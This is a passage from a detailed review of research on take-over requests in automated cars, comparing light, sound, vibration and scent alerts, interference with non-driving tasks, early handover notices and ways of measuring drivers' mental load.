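The comparison between vibration alone and all three alerts together is the more reliable one, because the same people did the same task with both. They responded 0.22 seconds sooner to the combination, a statistically significant difference in which a car travels about 7 metres at 120 km/h. Müller and Abendroth tested the tone only as part of the combination, so the faster response could come from the tone, the light or both.

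The drivers alerted by the light strip were a separate group using their own phones, which may have absorbed them more than a standard memory test and which they probably had to put down. Müller and Abendroth suggest another explanation, that a visual alert competes with a visual task. Their design can't separate these explanations from a weakness of the light itself, so the half-second gap may overstate the advantage of vibration. The light group's times were also about three times as spread out as those for the combination, perhaps partly because of the phones.

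*Unimodal and Multimodal Signals to Support Control Transitions in Semiautonomous Vehicles* (Salminen, Farooq and colleagues, 2019) compared a row of 23 red lights reflected in the windscreen with beeps and seat vibration. The 12 participants had to grasp the wheel and press a button. When they were playing a phone game and got no confirmation signal, they took 1.99 seconds to respond to the light, 2.08 to the vibration and 2.26 to the beeps, but these differences were not statistically significant. Only one participant had trouble noticing the light, and only once.

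The test conditions favoured the light. The laboratory was dim, the reflection was clearly brighter than the simulator screen, and the participants had practised with every signal. In a real car, sunlight on the windscreen could wash out such a reflection. The sound was only about 8 to 10 decibels louder than the engine noise, which may explain why it came last.

Salminen and colleagues also tested all three signals together, and participants responded in 1.80 seconds on average when they got no confirmation. This test always came last, so practice may explain the improvement. The mean rose to about 2.1 seconds when a beep confirmed that the driver had taken over, although most participants liked getting confirmation.

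Across these experiments, the delay with a light alone ranges from none for a bright reflection in a dim room to more than 17 seconds for a small icon. The end points and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the pattern suggests that "visual" is too broad a category. A wide, bright strip at the edge of vision could be a useful part of a combined alert.

### Faster but rougher

Hong and Yang (2022), in *Effect of multimodal takeover request issued through A-pillar LED light*, tested eight alerts with 36 drivers in a simulator. Each alert had either a tone or a spoken message, with or without lights on the posts beside the windscreen, and with or without vibration in the seat and backrest.

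Drivers reacted faster when the seat vibrated, but their steering deviated more. The lights had the same two effects, with weaker statistical support. Speech also led to larger steering deviations than the tone. Drivers may grab the wheel before they have looked properly when the seat shakes, which would explain both the faster reactions and the larger deviations. But a larger deviation isn't always a mistake, because some situations require a large steering movement.

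The signals also affected one another. With the lights on, drivers steered more steadily and had smaller skin conductance responses after a tone than after speech. With the lights off, they did better on both measures after speech. Hong and Yang conclude that designers must test whole combinations, because a signal that works well in one may work badly in another. The tone may have worked better with the lights because both are quick to take in, while a driver listening to words may find the light distracting.

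In the earlier experiment by Yun and Yang, the results for driving quality were mixed. Drivers reversed the steering wheel more often with all three signals than with just the visual signal and sound (1.14 against 0.81 reversals per second), which suggests more hurried corrections. But their position across the road varied less with all three signals than with vibration alone (a standard deviation of 1.26 against 1.63 metres).

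Lane position is also a poor measure of driving quality in this scene, because drivers had to leave their lane and return to it. Lane position varied least, by 0.27 metres, with the flashing circle alone, to which drivers responded far too late. A car that stays in its lane while heading for a wreck scores very well on this measure, so researchers need to report failures to respond alongside the quality figures.

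*Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, August 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a trade-off between fast responses and smooth driving. The study tested alerts that work without sound and analysed data from 40 people, aged 18 to 44, in a simulated Level 3 car at 60 mph (97 km/h). Half wore earplugs under headphones playing white noise, to simulate hearing loss. All did an on-screen puzzle, picking the odd one out of four options and saying the answer aloud. Roadworks then blocked the middle lane about 4 to 7 seconds ahead. Drivers had to brake to switch off the automation, then steer into the safer neighbouring lane.

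Each request came as a picture, a seat vibration or both, and with one of three kinds of content:

| Content | Picture | Vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Red circle | Middle row of motors |
| Instruction | Green arrow towards the safer lane | Pattern in the direction to steer |
| Information | Red car approaching from behind on one side | Pattern moving along that side of the seat |

Drivers made their first steering or braking movement after 1.38 seconds on average with picture and vibration together, 1.61 with the picture alone and 1.65 with vibration alone. They had turned the wheel by 2 degrees after 2.13, 2.50 and 2.55 seconds respectively. Drivers given the combined alert were about a quarter of a second faster to the first movement and about 0.4 seconds faster to the 2-degree turn.

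Chu and colleagues measured abruptness as the largest combined braking and sideways acceleration after the take-over (the square root of the sum of their squares). With the plain signal, the combined alert led to the harshest manoeuvres, at 9.08 m/s², compared with 8.15 for the picture and 8.11 for the vibration. All three values are close to the limit for good tyres on a dry road, so these were all emergency manoeuvres. However, drivers in a simulator don't feel the full force of braking and swerving, so they may be rougher than on the road.

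The same combination of two senses gave the lowest acceleration in the comparison, 7.60 m/s², when it included information about the approaching car, and 8.12 m/s² when it included an instruction, so combining senses did not in itself cause the harshness. The plain signal left drivers to check their mirrors and choose a lane, and they may have swerved harder because they chose later.

Averaged over all three ways of signalling, drivers moved 0.13 seconds sooner with the plain content than with the information, a difference of 3.5 metres at 97 km/h. They had largely lost this lead by the time they steered, when the three kinds of content no longer differed reliably overall. The combined signal with information, by contrast, reduced peak acceleration by 16%.

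Instructions given by vibration alone worked worst. Drivers took 2.94 seconds to steer, significantly longer than when the same instruction was shown as a picture or given both ways at once. This fits other experiments in which drivers had difficulty with vibrations that indicate a direction.

Simulated hearing loss made no significant difference to any measure. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and people who have just put in earplugs haven't had years to adapt to hearing less. The experiment does show that distracted drivers can respond quickly to alerts that make no sound, which also matters for hearing drivers in a noisy cabin.

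### What half a second is worth

The value of a faster response depends on how much time the driver has. The table compares responses after 2.5 and 2.0 seconds at 120 km/h. As before, the constant deceleration needed to stop is the speed divided by twice the time left.

| Time budget | Braking needed after 2.5 s | Braking needed after 2.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 11.1 m/s² | 8.3 m/s² |
| 5 s | 6.7 m/s² | 5.6 m/s² |
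| 7 s | 3.7 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² |
| 10 s | 2.2 m/s² | 2.1 m/s² |
| 20 s | 0.95 m/s² | 0.93 m/s² |

With a 4-second budget, half a second can determine whether the driver can stop in time. If a car travelling at 120 km/h can brake at 8 m/s², a driver who responds after 2.5 seconds hits a stationary obstacle at about 64 km/h, while one who responds after 2.0 seconds hits it at 24 km/h. With a 10-second budget, the same half-second changes the required braking so little that passengers would hardly notice.

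Improving the alert doesn't always help when drivers have little time, however. In an experiment by Roche and Brandenburg (2018), which Kim and colleagues review, a more urgent request made 52 drivers take over sooner when they had 7 seconds but made no significant difference when they had 3. The drivers could already see that the situation was dangerous. An alert can still save time by making drivers look up sooner, but a harsher beep helps little once they see a stopped car a short distance ahead.

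It's also unclear whether drivers keep the time they save. Kim and colleagues observe that the choice of alert matters less in the later stages of a take-over and when drivers have more time. In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, the time saved grew instead, but drivers had at most about 7 seconds and were told to respond promptly.

Drivers with more time seem to use it differently. Yun and Yang also had their drivers leave the motorway at a planned exit, with a request 15 seconds ahead. Adding vibration to the visual signal and sound shortened the response from 2.28 to 2.01 seconds, but drivers made the lane change later, after 15.98 seconds instead of 15.37. Both differences were statistically significant. Drivers had little reason to hurry at a planned exit.

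Chu and colleagues recommend a plain combined alert when time is short and one that describes the traffic when the driver has longer to prepare. This is sensible, but they did not compare short and long time budgets, so their advice for long ones is extrapolated from emergencies. A car that follows it would also have to predict its time budget correctly. Based on their experiment, mistakenly using the detailed alert in an emergency would cause an average delay of about 0.13 seconds, whereas a plain alert in an unhurried handover might make a driver swerve unnecessarily.

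Missed alerts are a problem at any time budget. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean take-over time in a condition and the standard deviation of those times, so conditions with slow averages usually also have some very slow drivers. A driver who took 19.93 seconds to respond, the time Yun and Yang measured for the flashing circle, would miss an exit announced 15 seconds ahead.

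## How the alert and the non-driving task interfere with each other

The experiments give little support to choosing an alert for the sense that the driver's task leaves free, such as a flashing light for a driver on a phone call or a beep for one reading a magazine. Drivers respond to a clear tone or vibration about equally fast whether they are reading, talking or watching a film. Having to look up or put something down slows them more than doing a task that uses the same sense as the alert.

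The alert also disturbs the non-driving task. Some drivers finish typing a message before they take over, and others go back to it after the danger has passed, while driving manually.

### Multiple resource theory

Most people can walk and talk at the same time, but few can read a book while following the news on the radio, even though one uses the eyes and the other the ears. Multiple resource theory explains this difference by assuming that people have several limited mental resources, and that two tasks interfere with each other more when they use the same ones. The psychologist Christopher Wickens separates these resources along four dimensions.

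| Dimension | Separate resources | Examples in an automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Perceiving and thinking; responding | Hearing a caller's question; answering it |
| Sense | Sight; hearing; touch (a later addition) | Reading a text; hearing a beep; feeling the seat vibrate |
| Code | Words; space | Reading a message; judging a gap in traffic |
| Kind of vision | Focal, for detail; ambient, for the wider scene | Reading an icon; noticing a light strip |

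The book and the radio use different senses but the same code, words, so they still compete.

To calculate how much two tasks interfere, Wickens adds up their demands and then adds a score for the resources they share:

interference = demand of task 1 + demand of task 2 + conflict

Demand is how hard a task is by itself. Conflict for any pair of resources ranges from 0, when people can use both at once without loss, to 1, when they can't combine them at all, as with speaking two sentences at the same time.

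To illustrate this for a take-over request, we can give reading and a phone call a demand of 2 each, and every alert a demand of 1. The conflict score starts at 0.2, because any two tasks compete a little. It rises by 0.2 if the alert and the task use the same sense, and by another 0.2 if both use words. A voice message during a phone call then scores 3.6, which is 2 for the call, 1 for the alert and 0.6 for the conflict.

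| Alert | While reading | During a phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Text message on a screen | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Tone | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Voice message | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Vibration | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Based on these scores, a driver who is reading should respond best to a tone or a vibration and worst to text, while a driver on a call should respond best to a light or a vibration and worst to a voice message. The most useful prediction to test in an experiment is that a tone works better than a light during reading, but a light works better during a call. Vibration should work equally well during both tasks.

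The choice of alert changes the total by at most 0.4, while a task that is one point harder adds a full point. The proportions depend on the weight given to the conflict, but with weights like these, a well-matched alert can't be expected to make up for a very absorbing task.

The scores also ignore where the driver is looking. A light is a poor alert for a driver who is reading mainly because she may not see it, whatever mental resources she has free. Researchers are still extending the calculation to account for this. In *A computational multiple resource theory approach to modeling dual task interference*, El Iskandarani, Wickens and colleagues (2025) had 39 people do a visual tracking task and a digit task in virtual reality. They examined how interference was affected by the angle between the two displays, the priority of each task and the resources the tasks shared.

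The non-driving task competes with driving as well as with the alert. Driving mostly needs sight, spatial judgement and the hands. Wandtner's (2018) doctoral thesis from Würzburg, *Non-driving related tasks in highly automated driving*, uses the theory to predict how different tasks affect a take-over. A spoken task should do little harm unless it is mentally hard. A visual task delays the look at the road, and a manual task delays the return of the hands. The worst combination should be a visual task on a handheld device, because the driver also has to find somewhere to put it.

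Wickens developed the theory mainly for tasks that people do at the same time, whereas a driver who gets a take-over request is supposed to stop one task and start another. Wandtner argues that the mental mechanisms are similar enough for the theory to apply. That is reasonable for the seconds when a driver is looking at the road but still thinking about a message. It is more doubtful for the alert, which may compete with the task only for the half second it lasts.

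### A sound that gets through anyway

Many psychologists expect a sudden sound to capture attention whatever the listener is doing, an effect known as auditory preemption. People can't close their ears, and a beep soon ends, so they have to deal with it at once. A symbol stays on the screen, so they can finish the paragraph they are reading first.

If preemption is strong, a tone should work better than a light even during a phone call, contrary to the prediction from the scores. A tone should also disrupt the non-driving task more than a light, because the driver drops the task at a moment she hasn't chosen.

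Before 2017 there was some evidence that matching mattered. Mohebbi, Gray and Tan (2009) found that drivers talking on a mobile phone reacted faster to a rear-end collision warning when it was a vibration than when it was a sound. But both theories are consistent with a vibration working well, so comparing a sound with a light distinguishes between them better.

### Reading, phoning and watching a film

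*Driver response times to auditory, visual, and tactile take-over requests* (Petermeijer, Doubek and de Winter, 2017) compared three non-driving tasks with 101 drivers in a fixed simulator, a complete BMW body surrounded by screens. One group of 33 read newspaper articles on a tablet on the centre console. Another 33 made a hands-free call and asked yes-or-no questions to work out which animal the experimenter had in mind. The remaining 35 watched an episode of a television comedy on the tablet.

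The car drove itself at 120 km/h and signalled each driver to take over six times, twice with each kind of alert. Every alert consisted of two 0.24-second pulses with a 0.1-second gap. The sound was a high beep of 2,700 hertz at about 81 decibels, the vibration came from 48 motors in the seat, and the light came from three red LEDs. Drivers had to take over for reasons such as a closed lane, roadworks or the end of a traffic jam, and they always had more than 10 seconds to do so.

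| Time from the alert until | Light | Sound | Vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road | 1.94 s | 1.57 s | 1.44 s |
| First turn of the wheel (0.25 degrees) | 2.29 s | 1.54 s | 1.47 s |
| Deliberate steering (2 degrees) | 5.93 s | 5.29 s | 5.48 s |

Drivers looked up and first moved the wheel significantly sooner after the sound or the vibration than after the light. The type of task made no significant difference. Callers first moved the wheel after 1.63 seconds on average, readers after 1.71 and film watchers after 1.94. There was also no sign that the advantage of one alert over another depended on the task (interaction p > 0.4 for all three measures). Petermeijer and colleagues had expected callers to respond sooner to the light than to the sound, but found no evidence of this.

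The differences between the alerts were no longer significant by the time of deliberate steering, and the researchers conclude that the early advantage fades. The averages only partly support this. Between the first turn of the wheel and deliberate steering, the lead of vibration over the light shrank from 0.82 to 0.45 seconds, but the lead of sound over the light shrank only from 0.75 to 0.64 seconds. Individual times varied much more by then, with a standard deviation of over 2 seconds, so gaps of this size were hard to distinguish from chance. Some drivers also never turned the wheel by 2 degrees, because a vehicle on the hard shoulder needed only a small correction.

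The lack of a significant interaction between alert type and task would be more convincing if each driver had done all three tasks. Different people did each task, so personal differences in speed blur the comparison. By a rough estimate from the published spread, the gap between sound and vibration would have had to differ between callers and readers by about 0.4 to 0.5 seconds to reach the researchers' 1% significance level. Competition for hearing during a half-second beep could easily delay callers by less than that.

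The callers also had their eyes free. In 94% of the callers' take-overs, the researchers could not calculate when the driver looked up, nearly always because the driver was already looking at the road. They left callers out of that measure, so its test for an interaction compared only readers with film watchers, who were both looking at the tablet. That comparison provides little evidence about whether callers and readers need different alerts.

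The design probably also removed some of the interference it was meant to find. Two of the three LEDs were beside the tablet for readers and film watchers, and above the steering wheel for callers, so each group had lights close to where it was looking. A real car would have to detect what the driver was doing to do this. The experimenter also paused the film when the alert came, so the sudden silence gave film watchers another cue and the dialogue could not mask the beep.

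The experiment shows that a loud beep works during a phone call, but not whether a voice message would. A voice message during a call has the highest conflict score, because the driver would have to follow two streams of speech at once.

### Missed lights

Yoon and colleagues (2019) also tested this question in *The effects of takeover request modalities on highly automated car control transitions*. They gave drivers visual, sound and vibration alerts while the drivers talked on the phone, used a smartphone, watched a video or did nothing. The task significantly affected take-over time, but the task and the alert again had no significant interaction.

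However, some drivers never took over when they got only a visual alert while talking on the phone or using a smartphone. Someone looking at a smartphone could easily miss a light. The failures during conversations are harder to explain with the theory, because a call leaves the eyes free and a light has the lowest interference score. Perhaps the callers were looking elsewhere, or were concentrating so hard on the conversation that they saw the light without taking it in.

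These failures to respond may also explain why a statistical test can miss a strong effect. Average response times usually leave out drivers who never respond, so an alert and a task can interfere badly with each other for a few drivers while the other drivers' times look similar across conditions.

Other experiments found little or no interference between the alert and the non-driving task. In Gold and colleagues (2016), drivers doing a verbal task took over as quickly after a sound as drivers with no task, though the task had minor effects on how well they drove. Wan and Wu (2018) tested several patterns of seat vibration on drivers who were reading, texting, watching videos, playing games or sleeping, and found no significant interaction between the pattern and the activity. These activities compete little with vibration, so the result fits both theories.

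### Eyes and hands matter more than the matching of senses

Wandtner tested the theory's predictions with four versions of a single task, which avoids comparing tasks that differ in how interesting they are. Thirty drivers in a moving simulator reproduced sentences of five or six words. They heard each sentence and said it aloud, read it and said it aloud, or read it and typed it on a tablet, which was either fixed to the centre console or held in their hands. In a fifth condition they had no task.

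The car was travelling at 120 km/h when it came over a hilltop and a broken-down car appeared 6 seconds ahead. A convoy was overtaking on the left, so the driver had to start braking within 4 seconds to stop in time. The take-over request was a warning sound and a red icon. All 30 drivers faced this situation once in each condition, in varying order.

The drivers who listened and spoke had one collision in 30 take-overs, compared with four for drivers with no task, four for those who read aloud, four for those who typed on the fixed tablet and seven for those who typed on the handheld one. If a sound competed with a task for hearing, the drivers who listened and spoke should have had the most trouble. With so few collisions, the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.10), and it would be odd to conclude that a spoken task makes people safer than no task. But the spoken task plainly didn't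 stop drivers hearing the warning.

Drivers took significantly longer to touch the wheel when they were holding the tablet than in any other condition. Of the 30 drivers, five put the tablet on the passenger seat first, 12 dropped it on their thighs, and 13 kept it in one hand and steered with the other. Nine drivers braked before they had a hand back on the wheel. Braking time also varied with the task and tended to be longer for visual tasks, but no two conditions differed reliably.

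Where the text is displayed can affect response time more than whether the driver is reading. In an experiment by Diederichs and colleagues (2015), which Wandtner reviews, drivers took longest to respond when they were reading on a handheld smartphone. When they read from a high-mounted display in the car, they responded about as quickly as drivers who were supervising the automation. Both groups of readers were using sight and words, so the calculation gives them the same conflict score, but the smartphone readers also had to put the phone down and move their eyes further.

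*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, sorts tasks by their visual, auditory, manual and mental demands. Visual tasks that also require thought lengthened take-over time, and adding a manual demand lengthened it further. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that holding a device slows drivers, and supports Wandtner's prediction about tasks that occupy both eyes and hands. Most other factors the researchers tested had no significant effect in most scenarios.

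However, a non-driving task does not always slow the driver's response. Neubauer and colleagues (2012) found that drivers who used a phone braked faster, and attributed this to greater alertness. Zeeb and colleagues (2016) found that several tasks had no effect on how long drivers took to touch the wheel or switch off the automation, but drivers who had been reading the news or watching a video steered less steadily afterwards than drivers with no task. Writing an email did not have this effect, although drivers rated it the most distracting task. Neither the response times nor the drivers' ratings would have identified the tasks that made steering worse.

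This suggests that car makers should first make sure every urgent alert includes a sound or a vibration, whatever the driver is doing. After that, keeping the non-driving task on a fixed screen near the driver's view of the road probably helps more than choosing between a tone and a vibration to suit the task.

### Breaking off, finishing first and starting again

Experiments on take-over requests usually measure how the non-driving task affects driving, not how the alert disrupts the task. Petermeijer and colleagues, for example, did not record how much of the article drivers remembered or whether they lost track of what they were reading. Drivers rated the vibration as more satisfying than the sound, but these ratings don't measure how much each alert disturbed their reading.

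Wandtner recorded what drivers did with the task. In the sentence experiment, the tablet or voice stopped automatically for 15 drivers when the request came, while the other 15 could choose whether to continue the task.

| Version of the task | Stopped for good | Stopped, then resumed while driving | Carried on throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear and speak | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Read and speak | 6 | 6 | 3 |
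| Read and type, fixed tablet | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Read and type, handheld tablet | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Most drivers kept talking through an emergency stop, and none kept typing on a handheld tablet. They seem to have judged the risk fairly well, because the tasks they dropped most often were also the ones they rated as least safe. More worryingly, the alert didn't end typing on the fixed tablet for eight of the 15 drivers. Seven stopped typing, braked, and then resumed typing while driving manually, and one typed throughout.

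Drivers were slower to stop the non-driving task when the situation was less urgent. In an earlier study, Wandtner offered drivers a texting task that earned them points, then asked them to take over before a sharp bend. Most of those who had started a sentence kept texting after the request. They also switched off the automation later, began to steer later and drove worse. They put their hands on the wheel as soon as drivers without the task did, which again shows that having hands on the wheel is weak evidence that a driver is ready to take over.

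Psychologists call this tendency task perseverance. People are reluctant to abandon a task when they have a clear goal, have already put effort into it and are near the end, and focusing on the goal can make them neglect something more important. The reward and the task's fixed pace, which made it hard to pause, may each have strengthened the effect. The sentences in the emergency experiment had no time limit, so drivers lost little by leaving one half finished. Many real activities are hard to pause, like the texting task with points. For example, an online game continues without the player, and a caller waits for an answer.

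A driver who does stop the task may still be thinking about the unfinished sentence. People tend to rehearse an interrupted task so they can resume it, which uses some of the attention they need for the traffic. In the calculation, the task's demand therefore doesn't fall to zero when the driver puts the tablet down.

The car can lock the device so that the driver cannot continue the task. In the emergency experiment, drivers whose task stopped automatically had their hands on the wheel significantly sooner than the others. They did not brake sooner, and six of the 15 had at least one collision, compared with five of the 15 who were free to continue. Nearly everyone still liked the lock, which scored 13.9 out of 15 for acceptance.

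This popularity may not hold outside the experiment. The drivers lost a sentence that an experimenter had given them, and they might feel differently about losing a message to their partner or the last minute of a match. A car can also lock only the devices it controls. The result on braking suggests that the lock helps little in an emergency, because most drivers drop the worst tasks on their own. It might be more useful during the next minute, if it kept them from going back to typing while still driving.

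### Giving the driver time to finish

Much of this conflict disappears if the driver knows in advance that she must stop the non-driving task. *The Effects of a Predictive HMI and Different Transition Frequencies on Acceptance* (Hecht, Kratzert and Bengler, 2020) describes a shift in research from sudden, time-critical take-overs to handovers that the car can predict. Predictable handovers leave time to notify the driver before the request itself.

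An early notice lets the driver choose where to break off. Suppose natural breaks in her activity, such as the end of a message or a page, come every 20 seconds, and the request arrives at a random moment. She has a 10% chance of reaching a break within 2 seconds and a 30% chance within 6 seconds, and she is certain to reach one within 20 seconds. A car with a planned exit ahead could also delay its notice until she had sent her message, but only if she was using the car's own screen, because it can't easily detect breaks in other activities, such as reading a paperback.

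Wandtner compared three versions of a car display with 36 drivers, 12 for each version. All three had a screen that showed upcoming handovers 5 kilometres ahead (2.5 minutes at 120 km/h) and gave a take-over request 6 seconds before the hazard. Two versions also gave a spoken notice 60 seconds ahead, such as "Work zone in two km. Please take back vehicle control." One of these repeated the notice 30 seconds later if the driver was still typing on a handheld tablet.

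The results were clearest when drivers were typing on the tablet and a broken-down car was ahead. Half of those who heard the spoken notice stopped typing within 15 seconds. All the drivers who heard it repeated had stopped by about 20 seconds before the hazard, and only one of those who heard it once was still typing when the take-over request came. Among drivers who had only the silent preview, nobody stopped for about 40 seconds, and about 40% were still typing at the request.

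The preview screen by itself therefore did little to make people stop. In the texting experiment with points, a similar preview helped drivers decide whether to start a new sentence. The difference makes sense, because drivers are more likely to glance at a screen after finishing a message than in the middle of one. To reach people who are already absorbed in a task, a notice needs sound or another signal that gets their attention.

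In the same situation, more than half the drivers who were repeating spoken sentences carried on through the take-over despite the voice alert, and seven of them had switched to manual driving after the notice without stopping the task. This is a much smaller problem than typing, given how well people drove with the spoken task.

With the extra time the notice gave them, some drivers took over immediately, and others waited until just before the automated section ended. Many of those who waited had already put the tablet away and were watching the road, so they weren't necessarily careless. After the notice, drivers spent a larger share of the time looking at the traffic, and the increase tended to be greater with the spoken notice than with the preview alone.

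Drivers who take over at once give up nearly a minute of automated driving, which matters if the car's main attraction is the time it frees. "Please take back vehicle control" encourages this because it doesn't mention that the driver may finish her message first. "Roadworks in one minute, get ready to drive" might preserve more of her time, though some drivers would then take over too late. Repeating the notice is a promising way to prevent that. In all six cases where the notice was repeated in the experiment, the driver stopped the non-driving task and took over immediately, but six cases aren't many.

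Early notices rely on car-to-car and map data, which will sometimes be out of date. A broken-down car two kilometres ahead may be gone by the time the driver gets there. She will then have stopped reading for nothing and, if she took over at once, driven a clear stretch of road by hand.

False notices could do more harm later, since Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum found that compliance dropped after false alarms. If the early notice and the urgent request sound alike, mistakes in one could weaken the response to the other, so it seems wise to make the notice gentle and quite different in sound. Liang and colleagues are concerned that a very early request may itself seem like a false alarm, but this applies mostly to a single request and less to a notice that a second signal confirms.

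### Reminders that leave the task alone

An alternative is to keep the driver informed throughout the drive without asking her to stop the non-driving task. Pandey (2021) tried this with vibration in *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis from Rice University. Multiple resource theory suggests that touch is a good channel for this, because games, films and calls mostly occupy the eyes and ears.

The 134 students in the analysis played a fruit-slicing game on a phone while a simulated Level 4 car drove. Level 4 cars don't rely on the driver as a fallback within the conditions they were designed for. Half the students wore an armband with two small vibration motors on the upper arm. The armband vibrated about 25 seconds before a hazard, which could be an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road or a road closure. Each hazard had its own vibration pattern, which the students had learned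 in 10 minutes of training. Students answered questions about the traffic during pauses in the simulation or at the end of the drive.

| Measure | With vibration | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards identified, out of 5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Looks up from the phone | 36 | 134 |
| Games played | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Average game score | 120 | 109 |

Students with the armband identified more hazards and looked up much less often, and both differences were statistically significant. Neither the number of games nor the score differed reliably, so the vibration didn't measurably harm the game. Students tended to disagree that the vibration was disruptive (about 2 out of 5).

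The students never had to take over, so this result does not show that a take-over alert would leave the task unaffected. Pandey designed the vibrations to be unobtrusive and stresses that they were neither take-over requests nor early notices of one. An alert that has to make someone put down a phone can hardly aim to be unobtrusive. Pandey also points out that the experiment is not a strong test of multiple resource theory, since it included no visual or spoken cue that should have interfered with the game.

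The drop from 134 glances to 36 over the 16 minutes of driving, or from about eight a minute to about two, may be a drawback in a Level 3 car. The students with the armband had learned a code for five hazards, so they knew which one was coming. A driver who relies on such a code and stops looking up will know less about anything the code leaves out, such as a motorcycle in the next lane. Drivers can also misread the code. Students answered fewer questions correctly about roadworks, whose vibration pattern some of them confused with the one for an animal.

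Reading and phone calls also leave the sense of smell free. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3*, added peppermint scent to a take-over tone. An experimenter sprayed the scent on a cue given either with the tone or 3 seconds before it, as an early reminder. A third condition had only the tone. The 18 drivers had no non-driving task and watched the road for 20 minutes before each request, so the experiment can't show whether scent disturbs a task less than sound does.

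The scent was unreliable even as an early reminder. Drivers reported noticing it in 8 of 13 trials when it was sprayed with the tone, but in only 2 of 8 when it was sprayed earlier. Nobody measured when the smell reached them. Average take-over time was 2.12 seconds with the early scent, 3.18 seconds when scent and tone came together, and 3.78 seconds with the tone alone. But technical faults left only 33 of the 54 planned trials, the times come from 26 of those, and each condition had its own driving scenario. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the early scent helped, and there is little reason to think it did, since most drivers in that condition didn't notice it.

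A smell also lasts far longer than the alert needs to. The researchers aired the room for at least five minutes after each scented trial, and a car would probably need similar airing before it could use scent for a second request. Tang and colleagues used peppermint with sounds and vibrations to wake 60 people from light sleep before a take-over. A lingering smell may matter less in that case because the aim is to keep the driver awake.

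## The mental load of each alert

Experiments have not yet reliably ranked lights, tones, voice messages and vibrations by mental load, the share of a driver's mental capacity that a task takes up. An alert lasts about a second, but researchers usually measure load over a whole take-over or drive, so their scores mix the effort of understanding the alert with the effort of whatever came before and after it.

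### Three sources of load

A driver who is texting when the car sounds a tone may still be composing the message in her head while she has to recognise the tone, find out what is happening on the road and deal with it. A high mental load score could come from the texting, the tone or the driving.

*Adaptive multi-modal interface model concerning mental workload in take-over request* (Chen, Sawaragi and Hiraoka, 2021) divides the take-over into stages. Before the alert, the driver's mental load depends only on the non-driving task. Between the alert and the driver's first action, it depends on that task and on the sense the alert uses. While the driver works out the situation, it depends on the traffic and on how well the alert describes it.

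These phases overlap, and an alert can shift load from one to another. A voice message such as "Roadworks ahead, keep left" takes more effort to understand than a beep, but it leaves the driver less to work out when she looks up. The total load may be the same for both. A car maker probably cares most about the total, but researchers have to measure the load in each phase to explain why one alert is better than another.

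### How researchers measure load

| Measure | What researchers record | What it can detect | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX questionnaire | Ratings of six kinds of demand | Load of a whole take-over or drive | Memory, and how well drivers think they did |
| Detection response task | Responses to a small repeated signal | Load that lasts, such as that of reading | How hard drivers try to respond |
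| Skin conductance | Sweat on the fingers | Arousal a few seconds after an alert | Surprise, stress, heat |
| Heart rate | Heartbeats | Load over a minute or more | Movement, stress |
| Pupil size | Images from an eye camera | A rise in effort within about a second | Brightness |
| Brain signals | Voltages on the scalp | Fast changes in effort | Muscle movement |

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), introduced in 1986, is the most common of these measures. After a task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands and their own effort, frustration and performance. Researchers usually average the six ratings and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 100.

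Mental load scores can differ widely between non-driving tasks. Chen and colleagues reuse data from an earlier simulator experiment in which ten people did nine tasks at the wheel. On average, the participants rated answering simple questions at 45, doing sums they heard at 62, talking on a mobile phone at 75 and texting at 77.5. They were still driving or supervising the car, so a Level 3 driver might give lower ratings.

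The detection response task measures mental load during a task instead of afterwards. *Age-Related Differences in the Cognitive, Visual, and Temporal Demands*, a study of in-car information systems, describes the standard procedure. From time to time, a small device vibrates or a light changes from orange to red, and the driver responds by pressing a switch worn on her finger against the steering wheel. As her load rises, she responds more slowly and misses more signals.

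This method works for a task that lasts several minutes, but it can hardly measure the mental load of an alert. The alert lasts only one second, so at most one signal would occur during it, and drivers could confuse a vibrating signal with a vibration alert. Chen and colleagues also warn that the extra task can disturb the main one.

Researchers can record body signals throughout the drive without the driver having to do anything. Azimi and colleagues cite studies that link a faster heart rate and higher skin conductance during demanding tasks with worse take-overs. In *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020), body signals differed with the non-driving task, the traffic density and the time budget before the researchers saw any difference in how people drove.

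Several of these signals change too slowly to isolate the effect of the alert. The heart beats once or twice a second, and Meteier, Capallera and colleagues (2023) calculated most of the measures in *A dataset on the physiological state and behavior of drivers* over periods of 60 to 120 seconds. Skin conductance starts to rise one to three seconds after a stimulus, when the driver may already be steering. A rise could therefore come from the alert, the sight of a crashed car or the effort of avoiding it.

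Pupils and brain signals react fast enough to measure the load of a single alert, but researchers have had trouble recording them in driving simulators. Chen and colleagues got usable pupil data from only two of their first ten participants. They then recorded 15 more people with another eye tracker. The pupil data from this group did not differ reliably between tasks, although the questionnaire ratings did.

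In one of the two experiments from *Your Interface, Your Control*, 37 drivers wore a cap with 24 electrodes. The researchers calculated the ratio of theta brain waves, which grow stronger with mental effort, to alpha waves, which grow weaker. The ratio did not change significantly with the time budget, the surroundings or the non-driving task. Drivers' questionnaire ratings did change with the time budget and the surroundings, so the load probably varied and the electrodes did not detect it. The researchers attribute this to the drivers' movements, which disturb the recording.

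### Why a questionnaire can hardly isolate a one-second alert

If a driver's rating reflects her average load over the 30 seconds around a take-over, and that load is usually 40 out of 100, an alert that doubles her load for one second raises the average to only 41.3. Ratings differ far more than that from person to person. In one simulator test, the standard deviation was 17 points. To detect a difference of 1.3 points between two groups, researchers would need about 2,600 people in each. If the same people rated both alerts, researchers would need fewer, but probably still several hundred.

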